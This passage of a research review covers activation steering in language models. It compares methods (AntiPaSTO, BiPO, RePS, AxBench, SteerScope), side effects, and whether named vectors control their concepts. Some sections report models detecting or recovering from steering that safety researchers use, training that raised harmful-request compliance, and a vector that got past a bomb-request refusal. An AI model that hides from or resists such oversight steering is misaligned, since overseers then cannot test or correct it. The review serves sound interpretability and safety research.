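| Qwen3 14B* | 25.7 | 8.3 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B* | 9.4 | 19.9 | 12 | 15 |

AntiPaSTO beats simple prompts on seven of the eight models with or without the weights, although the weights change the size of its advantage. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the weights help the prompts. Simple prompts often changed many answers, but almost as many in the wrong direction as in the right one. On the Gemma model, they flipped 33.9% correctly and 27.8% wrongly.

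The comparison with arithmetic steering is less secure. Clark says arithmetic steering fails at every model size, with scores of at most 0.9, but the table lists 6.1 for Qwen3 4B. Without the weights, that score becomes 17, slightly above the adapter's 16. The paper's summary of larger models also lists a score of 0.0 for prompts on Qwen3 14B, while the full table lists 8.3.

The scores for the larger models overstate how well the adapter works. Most random starting points failed on these models, some through numerical errors and others through overfitting, and the reported score is the best result from a search. The prompts had no comparable search. Clark, who did most of the work on a single second-hand graphics card, attributes the failures to limited experimentation rather than to model size itself. The results are consistent with that view, because the method did worse on the 4-billion-parameter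 Gemma than on the 1- or 12-billion-parameter versions.

The adapter steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly even after a search. Its reported score was 9.4, against 19.9 for the prompts. Without the weights, the gap narrows to 12 against 15, but the adapter also flipped 50.6% of the control answers. Clark's only explanation is possible differences in architecture or training.

Which direction is easier to steer in a given run is mostly a matter of chance. Across 500 runs, only 8% of questions were consistently easier to push one way than the other. If models had a fixed order of values, such as harmlessness before honesty, the same questions should be harder to push in the same direction each time. Qwen3 models were the exception, since on average they were easier to steer towards dishonesty. Most of these resistance patterns therefore reflect the random starting point rather than the model's values.

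### How further training changes steerability

OLMo 3's developers released its intermediate versions, so researchers can study the model at several stages of training. After pretraining, the developers trained it on example responses and then split it into two branches. They trained Instruct with preference and reinforcement learning for chat, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and they trained Think on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Clark trained adapters on seven versions.

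| Version of OLMo 3 7B | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Example responses | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Think, example responses | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Think, after preference training | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Preference training reduced the adapter's score by about 70% in both branches. Afterwards, the score fell further in the Instruct branch and recovered in the Think branch. Clark suggests that safety training adds a filter near the output that blocks attempts to override the model's persona, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure easier to control.

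No experiment tests that mechanism, and the scores are weak evidence for it. All seven are between 0 and 6.4, and the runs on Gemma differed by about 5 points. Repeating each stage with several starting points would show whether the order of the scores is more than noise. Clark also describes the prompting baseline as roughly zero for this family, although simple prompts scored 10.8 after training on example responses, higher than the adapter scored at any stage. Prompts stopped working after that stage, so the drop in steerability may have less to do with internal directions than with how the later versions respond to requests to take on a persona.

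### Gradient methods that learn from example answers

Other researchers also train steering edits by gradient descent, but on full answers. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) because vectors computed from multiple-choice letters sometimes failed to represent the behaviour. In one example, they asked Llama 2 Chat whether to keep a buried hoard of gold secret, put the letter of the greedy option after the question, and added a wealth-seeking vector. The model still went on to recommend acting with integrity.

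BiPO therefore trains the vector on what the model writes. Each example has a question q, a full answer r_T that shows the target behaviour, and an answer r_O that shows the opposite. Training minimises

−log σ( dβ [ log P_v(r_T)/P(r_T) − log P_v(r_O)/P(r_O) ] )

P is the original model's probability of an answer, and P_v is its probability with the vector dv added. The sign d is +1 or −1 at random, and β, usually 0.1, controls how far the model may drift. If adding the vector raises the log probability of the target answer from −40 to −36 and lowers that of the opposite answer from −38 to −41, the bracket is 4 − (−3) = 7, σ(0.7) is 0.67, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the log probabilities move the other way. AntiPaSTO also trains for two-way control, but checks it mainly on activations and needs no answers.

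Representation finetuning (ReFT) learns a more flexible edit. Its strongest version learns a few directions and replaces the activation's value along them with a target that depends on the activation. For example, if the direction is (0, 1), the activation is (3, 1) and the learned target for this activation is 5, the edit produces (3, 5). The edit is usually trained to reproduce example answers that show the wanted behaviour.

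Clark classes both methods as supervised because people decide which output is positive. As with contrastive activation addition, the labels often mark a behaviour rather than a preference. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write the target answers, many of which no one would prefer, such as mentioning apple trees in reply to an unrelated request. They call the data preference pairs, but no person compared the answers. The main difference from AntiPaSTO is that a model has to write examples of the behaviour. This is harder when the model can't produce good examples or people can't recognise them.

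Wu and colleagues proposed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which removes BiPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. They argue that this penalty works against steering, which often aims for answers that are very unlikely under the original model. RePS raises the probability of the steered answer relative to the ordinary one, and gives the steered answer extra weight if it is improbable under the original model. It also trains the vector to remove the steered behavior, by deleting the activation's component along the vector and favoring the ordinary answer.

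The test covers concepts found by sparse autoencoders, with 72 pairs of answers for each. Another model scores every output from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. On Gemma 2 9B, with steering at layer 20, a single vector trained with RePS scored 0.89 and one trained to reproduce the example answers scored 0.79. A mean difference scored 0.32 and a sparse autoencoder feature scored 0.19. A written prompt scored higher than all of these, at 1.08.

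These results support Clark's view that optimised directions control a model better than directions computed from averages. But optimisation alone isn't enough, because BiPO scored only 0.22 in the same test, below the mean difference. Wu and colleagues' explanation for BiPO's failure may also apply to AntiPaSTO, which limits how far probabilities may move. That limit may do little harm when the goal is to change a close decision, but a lot when it is to make a model do something it almost never does.

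More elaborate edits also did worse than a single vector with RePS on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The vector scored 1.27, a LoRA adapter 0.98 and a ReFT edit 0.44, although the search over settings for the adapters may have been too small. AntiPaSTO's trouble with larger models fits this pattern. Nobody has yet trained a plain vector with AntiPaSTO's loss and two-word prompts to test whether the rotation's benefits justify its fragility.

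*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to train steering vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which AntiPaSTO failed, and on its 70-billion-parameter version. The training pairs were answers that sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The researchers trained 32 vectors across the two models and found that the middle layers worked best. Seeking a relationship is a way of speaking, though, while DailyDilemmas measures changes in decisions. A fair comparison would train BiPO on answers that do and don't show honesty, then score it on the same dilemmas. Clark didn't run this comparison, so it isn't known how much a user loses by supplying two words instead of full answers.

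## How reliably steering works, and how it compares with prompting

Most papers on steering report an average over many prompts, which can hide prompts where the vector has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Suppose a vector is meant to make a model choose a certain kind of answer. Across three questions, that answer's score relative to the alternative rises by 3, rises by 1.5, and falls by 1.5. The average is a gain of 1, even though the vector made the intended answer less likely on one of the three questions.

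### Prompts on which steering backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual prompts. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which a language model had written to test an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call a question anti-steerable if the line slopes down, which means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

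The slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half the questions were anti-steerable. On the questions about preferring small immediate rewards, the slopes fell into two clusters, with the average between them.

The answer letters explained much of this variation in some sets of questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues had made "A" the positive answer in half of the pairs, which cancels the letter out of the mean difference. But the model still responded more strongly to the vector when the positive answer had a particular letter, "B" for corrigibility and "A" for self-awareness.

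Steering vectors computed from plain questions were also tested with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that steered well in one setting usually steered well in the other, though the effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

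Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 sets of questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Steering moved the score gap the wrong way on about a third of all questions, from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. The share of answers that changed for the worse may be smaller, because a question counts as anti-steerable even if the gap only falls from 5 to 4.9 and the model gives the same answer. Some of these questions may also reflect the overshooting that Im and Li found, where the model already favoured the target answer.

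### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. One is how closely the activation differences from individual pairs match the direction of their average, which is the steering vector.

Suppose four pairs for one behaviour give the differences

(4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1), (4, −1)

and four pairs for another behaviour give

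(4, 1), (4, −1), (−1, 4), (−1, −4)

All eight differences have length 4.1. The first behaviour's vector is (4, 0), and its cosine with each of that behaviour's four differences is 0.97. The second behaviour's vector is (1.5, 0), and its cosine is 0.97 with two of that behaviour's differences and −0.24 with the other two.

Suppose the behaviour becomes more likely on a question when the activation moves along that question's own difference. The first vector moves the activation forward by 3.9 on all four questions. The second moves it forward by 1.5 on two questions and backward by 0.4 on the other two, so its average effect is still positive, at about 0.5, even though it makes the behaviour less likely on half of the questions.

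The disagreement also makes the vector shorter, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. In the example, a typical difference is as long as the vector for the first behaviour and 2.7 times as long as the vector for the second. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that in real data this ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the ratio is one divided by their average cosine with the vector. A ratio of 2 then corresponds to a typical angle of 60 degrees and a ratio of 4 to about 76 degrees, so even for the most steerable behaviours the differences are far from sharing a single direction.

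The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector, measured by the index d′ described earlier. In the thesis, linear classifiers trained on the same activations separated the two groups much better than the steering vector did, even for a behaviour that steered badly. This doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour clearly along some other direction, because with only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear classifier can split almost any grouping of them perfectly.

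Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. No type clearly worked better than the others, although vectors built from the same questions sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The same behaviours were easy or hard to steer whichever prompts were used.

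Putting an instruction before each question made the activation differences agree so closely that ten pairs were usually enough for a stable vector. It didn't make steering more reliable, probably because the instruction itself supplied the shared difference. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but raising it by changing the format doesn't help.

That experiment is also the most relevant one for methods that don't use labelled answers. Most of its seven versions fill in an answer that someone has marked as showing the behaviour, but one uses only opposite instructions and reads the activation before the model answers, much as AntiPaSTO does with its two words. Steering vectors built this way were about as unreliable as the rest. Depending on the version, steering moved the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions.

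### Predicting which layers and concepts will work

Both predictors require a set of contrast pairs. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a check that requires only prompts with known next words. It applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations as if that layer were the last one (a technique called the logit lens) and counts how often the correct word ranks first.

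Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and similar prompts. For each concept, the steering vector was the mean difference in activations between prompts whose correct answer was the target word and prompts with the other answer. The logit lens's best accuracy across layers predicted how far steering could raise the target word's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. For continents, the lens was right about 70% of the time, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the lens was right less than 5% of the time, and steering typically added less than one point.

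To explain the failures, Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answer from each layer. Comparing the network's results with the lens's gives three cases.

| Can the trained network recover the answer? | Can the logit lens? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method will work at this layer |
| Yes | No | A mean difference will fail, but a nonlinear method might work |
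| Yes | Yes | A mean difference will work |

The usual advice to steer at the middle layers does not always work. In Gemma 2 2B, the network could recover factual answers at layer 15 of 26 more than 70% of the time, while the lens never could. Steering had no effect at layer 15 but worked at layer 22. In a small Llama model, steering refusal did work at the middle layer, so the advice may suit broad behaviours better than facts.

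The check is most convincing for the probability of a single next word, which is what Billa measured. The lens and the steering test both depend on the unembedding matrix, so some of the correlation is built in. The correlation also fell to 0.18 across five families of questions that differed in format and number of answers, and a correlation that weak could easily be chance. Someone who wants to steer honesty over several paragraphs can't assume the lens will help.

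A concept can also be easy to read from a model's activations and still give no useful steering vector. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it must combine six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it hits a dead end. A computer can check at every step whether the target is still reachable, which gave them exact labels. By the end of an attempt, a linear probe could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. But steering with the probe's direction, a mean difference or a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. The model may represent that it has gone wrong without using that information to choose its next step. Larger models may behave differently.

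### AxBench

The studies above test whether steering has the intended effect, but a user also needs to know whether it works better than prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues, several of whom later proposed RePS, compared the two on a large scale in *AxBench* (2025).

AxBench used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, taken from the published descriptions of autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as examples without it. At test time, the steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

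The final score is the harmonic mean of a language model's three ratings of the answer, each 0, 1 or 2:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0, as does a string of repeated words about the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions and measured the score on the other half.

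| Method | What it learns from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | The concept's description | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | Answers containing the concept | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Answers containing the concept | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | Answers with and without the concept | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | Answers with and without the concept | 0.239 |
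| Autoencoder feature | Unlabelled text | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled answers | Unlabelled text, then answers with and without the concept | 0.157 |
| First principal component | Answers containing the concept | 0.105 |

None of these methods used human preference labels. The autoencoder features are the only directions that researchers found without examples of the concept, and they did badly even though the concepts came from the features' own descriptions. Wu and colleagues partly blame those descriptions, which often name particular words and miss broader ideas. The gap between the features and the mean difference is also smaller than the scores suggest. When the researchers compared the two concept by concept, the mean difference had a win rate of only 59%, counting ties as half a win.

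The mean difference was the best method at a separate task, detecting whether a passage contains a concept. It ranked a passage with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, compared with 70% for the autoencoder features. As in the number puzzle, a direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly.

Prompting gained much more from the larger model than steering did. The prompting score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for steering with the mean difference stayed at about 0.24. If that trend continues, steering will be hardest to justify on the most capable models, at least for behaviour that a prompt can describe.

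*AxBench* covers a narrow kind of behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises it for using very specific concepts and randomly sampled test instructions that don't probe the concept in question. Steering a model to mention a bridge is also very different from steering it to choose honesty over tact.

### Newer scores on the benchmark

Trained methods have since closed most of the gap with prompting. RePS came much closer than the mean difference did. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit, whose strength varies from token to token, to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. One version, A-PSR, beats prompting on the benchmark's overall score.

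In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported scores of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B. LoRA scored about 0.64 on this model in the original paper, so results from different papers aren't directly comparable. Tuning the adapter for a higher score made its answers less like the reference answers.

Autoencoder features have also improved on their earlier poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that these features can come close to LoRA's score if a supervised procedure selects and names them. The directions still come from unlabelled text, but choosing among them requires labelled examples, so this is weak evidence for steering without labels.

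Some of the highest steering scores also come with lower output quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only settings at which the judge's ratings for fluency and instruction following both reached a minimum. Across 50 concepts and three models, a minimum of 1.0 barely changed the scores. With minimums above 1.2, scores fell sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.7, there was no concept on which every method passed.

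### Counting side effects

Steering can damage more than fluency and instruction-following. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SteerScope, a wider evaluation that compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Eleven of its 15 measures cover side effects, including general knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness, harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

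For each measure, Yang and colleagues subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and divided the difference by the measure's range. They then averaged the results. A composite of 0.12 means an average loss of 12 points out of 100. That average could come from a loss of 12 points on every measure, or from 66 points on two measures and none on the other nine.

No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, the strongest competitor to prompting, raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, with a composite side effect of 0.12. For most methods, side effects grew with steering strength. Someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce may still accept larger side effects, and a different weighting of the eleven measures could suit some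 users better.

The comparison is slightly biased towards steering, because Yang and colleagues tuned the strength of each steering method on the same prompts they used to report its results. Prompting has no strength to tune, so it didn't get this advantage.

After training on English examples, they also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. The first three columns of numbers are score changes in English, on scales from 0 to 2, and the last is the share of the overall improvement that remained in the other languages.

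| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Simple fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

With most steering methods, the answers expressed the concept about as strongly in the new languages as in English, but overall scores fell because the answers became less relevant and less fluent. With the mean difference, the loss in relevance more than doubled.

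Clark compared AntiPaSTO only with simple prompts. In the table, answers to the simple prompt expressed the concept less strongly than answers to the prompt written by a language model, and lost nearly three times as much relevance. A carefully written prompt might therefore have narrowed AntiPaSTO's lead.

Methods that compute a direction without training, such as the mean difference, principal components and autoencoder features, generally had worse trade-offs than trained ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it uses feedback from what the model writes. Whether a method checks its effect on the output may therefore matter more than how much a person labelled. AntiPaSTO checks its effect during training, but SteerScope doesn't include it, contrast-consistent search or the searches for unnamed behaviours. Of the methods that need no examples of the concept, SteerScope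 covers only autoencoder features.

The mean difference does have one practical advantage. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it reached a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed many more to approach theirs.

### How steering one behaviour moves others

General tests can miss changes in a model's manner, such as becoming less cautious or more talkative. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured these changes across 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, by steering one behaviour at a time and rating all the others. They computed a mean-difference vector for each behaviour from prompts that encourage or suppress it. This takes written prompts but no labelled answers, so the findings apply to the simplest kind of label-free steering.

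Only 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted in Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and only 47 did in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Ong and colleagues used the vectors that worked to steer the models at five strengths on 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry complaints. A separate model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each steered behaviour, they fitted a line to the ratings of every other behaviour and calculated how much each one's rating changed between the weakest and strongest settings. If steering for concision lowered the expertise rating from 3.0 to 2.6, the result would be −0.4.

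Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007. Some of these side effects are harmless overlap between behaviours, since a model that explains things in more depth will also seem more thorough.

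A trade-off between elaborating and being brief accounted for about 64% of the variation. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't simply that some vectors make the model write more.

Steering towards one behaviour often affected a second, while steering towards the second had no significant effect on the first. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

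This undermines the common safety check of measuring the cosine between a new vector and the vector for something important, such as refusal. The cosine is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict two opposite effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation between pairs, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

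Ong and colleagues instead used unsteered text to learn how a change at the steered layer usually affects a later layer, then applied a probe for the other behaviour at that later layer. Among the side effects the method predicted to be large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to decide which side effects to test first, though the predicted direction was wrong in more than a fifth of cases.

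### Models that notice the vector

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model to see how it would behave if it were, for example, less honest. This works best if the model can't detect the steering, but some models can. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models detected an added concept vector at moderate rates and never reported one when none had been added. Models with only pretraining couldn't do this, so the ability seems to come from later training.

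In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found lower rates in seven chat models, which noticed a vector between 0% and 8% of the time. The rate probably depends on the model, the strength and how the researcher asks. They then trained the models to report vectors computed as the mean difference in activations between a prompt about a concept and prompts about neutral words. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training and named the concept 71.2% of the time, again with no false alarms.

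The trained models detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean difference, but almost never detected a first principal component of the same length, so they had not learned to recognise steering in general.

Training models to detect steering vectors didn't help them resist steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths problems from 83% to 13%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%.

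Some models partly recover from steering in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them with unrelated autoencoder features. When Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability with a feature for body positions turned up, it began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation while still being steered.

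Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of theirs. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers. Vectors computed from contrasting Wikipedia text gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the recovery doesn't depend on autoencoder features.

Much of this self-correction is probably the model reacting to its own text rather than to the change in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did in the same test. But it is harder to explain in this way why the model stayed on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, text after a natural correction improved about twice as much as text that continued from an on-topic passage of the same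 length.

At these rates most users would rarely see a recovery, but a prompt can raise them. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. An operator who steers a model for safety would therefore have to test it on prompts where users add such an instruction.

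## Whether a direction controls the concept it is named after

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the prompts that produced it. For example, if a vector computed from "You are honest" and "You are dishonest" makes a model more honest, they call it the honesty vector. The name implies that the model represents honesty along one direction, and that moving along it changes honesty rather than something broader, such as a habit of sounding principled. Even a reliable change in behaviour doesn't establish either claim.

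### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no test of behaviour can single out one steering vector. For a small change in an activation, the later layers act roughly like a matrix J, the Jacobian, which turns the change into a change in next-word scores. Steering with v therefore changes the scores by αJv. If the later layers ignore some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

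J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors share the effect. Testing more prompts doesn't help if the later layers ignore v₀ on all of them.

If the toy model has a third number that no read-out vector uses, the read-out vector for "No" is (0.5, 1, 0). Adding either (−1, 2, 0) or (−1, 2, 7) raises the score of "No" by 1.5, although the cosine between these two vectors is only 0.30.

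The argument holds only for small edits, because layer normalisation makes the third number matter when it is large. It also doesn't establish how many directions a real model ignores. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated this by counting the directions along which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They assume that later layers ignore the rest, but those layers might respond strongly to a direction along which activations rarely vary. With one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of the space would count as ignored in either model even if the later layers ignored nothing.

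Their main experiment used mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random vector of length one to each, at right angles to it, then steered the models with and without the addition and had classifiers score how strongly the answers showed the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

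This is weak evidence, because a random vector has only a small component along any particular direction. Adding one to the steering vector would probably not change the effect on the trait, even if the model represented the trait along exactly one direction. The result shows that a steering vector still works with noise added, but not that a second meaningful direction has the same effect.

Another test measured next-word scores and made the added vector as long as the steering vector. If the addition had no effect on the later layers, the scores would stay the same. The addition changed the scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

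Venkatesh and Kurapath instead note that these changes were only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the gap between steering with v and with an unrelated random vector. But adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to v moves it by one length, while v and a random vector are about 1.41 lengths apart. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and all five Qwen ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

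Venkatesh and Kurapath also compare the mean difference with the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, but Cohen's d between the resulting scores was only 0.19. They conclude that two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions had equivalent effects. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The paper plots trait scores from zero strength upwards for the mean difference, with and without the random addition, but not for the principal component. The principal component's sign is also arbitrary, and reversing it would change the cosine to +0.54.

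Deliberately searching for other vectors with the same effect gives better evidence. One researcher started from a vector, found with Mack and Turner's method, that made Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat answer requests with computer code. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model wrote a Python class called Bomb. The researcher then trained new vectors at layer 8, one at a time, to produce the same activations at layer 16 as the first, with each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors, out of a possible 2,048, made the model write code, and the effect carried over to other prompts.

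The original vector had a length of 7, and the new ones needed a length of about 20. When the researcher shortened some of the new ones to 7, the model refused as it normally would. The new vectors may therefore affect the same thing less directly.

Perpendicular vectors can raise the same score. If the score for writing code is h₁ + h₂, adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises it by 1, because each has a component along (1, 1). The squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of 0.035 with a single code direction. At length 20, each would move the activations 0.7 along that direction, as far as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1 would.

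If this is right, averaging the vectors should strengthen the shared part relative to the rest. The model refused when steered with the average of the first 20, but the average of 20 perpendicular vectors is less than a quarter as long as each of them. When the averages were scaled back up, the model wrote code again. The model may therefore have only one code direction, but getting code from any one of the 800 vectors doesn't show that the vector is that direction.

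### Whether steering recreates the model's own state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a vector that makes a model do a task also puts the model in the state it normally reaches when doing that task.

The researchers first showed that editing an activation can change a state the model goes on to use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the written state so that it represented the opposite bit, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed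 to match.

They then tested function vectors, computed by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Each prompt gave ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and then a new word. A shuffled version paired the example words with the wrong translations. They edited the activation at the shuffled prompt's last token and measured how much the correct answer gained relative to the alternative. The table gives each gain as a share of the gain from copying in the unshuffled prompt's last-token activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

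| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steer with a vector as long as the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steer with the vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they evidently didn't recreate the activation the model has at that layer when the examples are correct. Subtracting the vector a few layers later removed its effect, so it hadn't caused a change that could persist without it.

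Shih and colleagues tried only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and edited only the last token. Other tasks may behave differently. Their comparison with other vectors of the same length also gave a worrying result in Qwen, where a vector for a different task improved the past-tense answer at least as much as the past-tense vector did. In Llama, only the past-tense vector worked.

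### The competing-target test

Steering studies usually compare a vector with no steering or with random vectors. Neither comparison would show whether a vector for another task works equally well. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, October 2026) proposes testing this by comparing each vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept.

Their rival concepts were two moral theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule the person is acting on, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much good the act does for everyone affected. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception uses the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. The test therefore covers the reasons in an answer as well as the decision.

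To build the vectors, they gave the model 64 moral situations from two published collections. They presented each situation with a neutral instruction, which asked for a decision and its reasons, and with an instruction that also named and defined a framework. The vector for that framework was the average difference between the two activations at the last token, at layer 20 of 32. They also computed versions with a principal component and with a classifier.

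Next, they steered the model with each vector on eight new situations. Another language model scored every answer for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the answer used, how the answer applied that standard to the situation, and how well the standard supported the conclusion. It gave no points for mentioning Kant by name. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1.

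Finally, they compared the vectors. Writing Y_K for the Kantian score, Y_U for the utilitarian score, and v_K and v_U for the two vectors, the specificity is

½ [ Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K) ]

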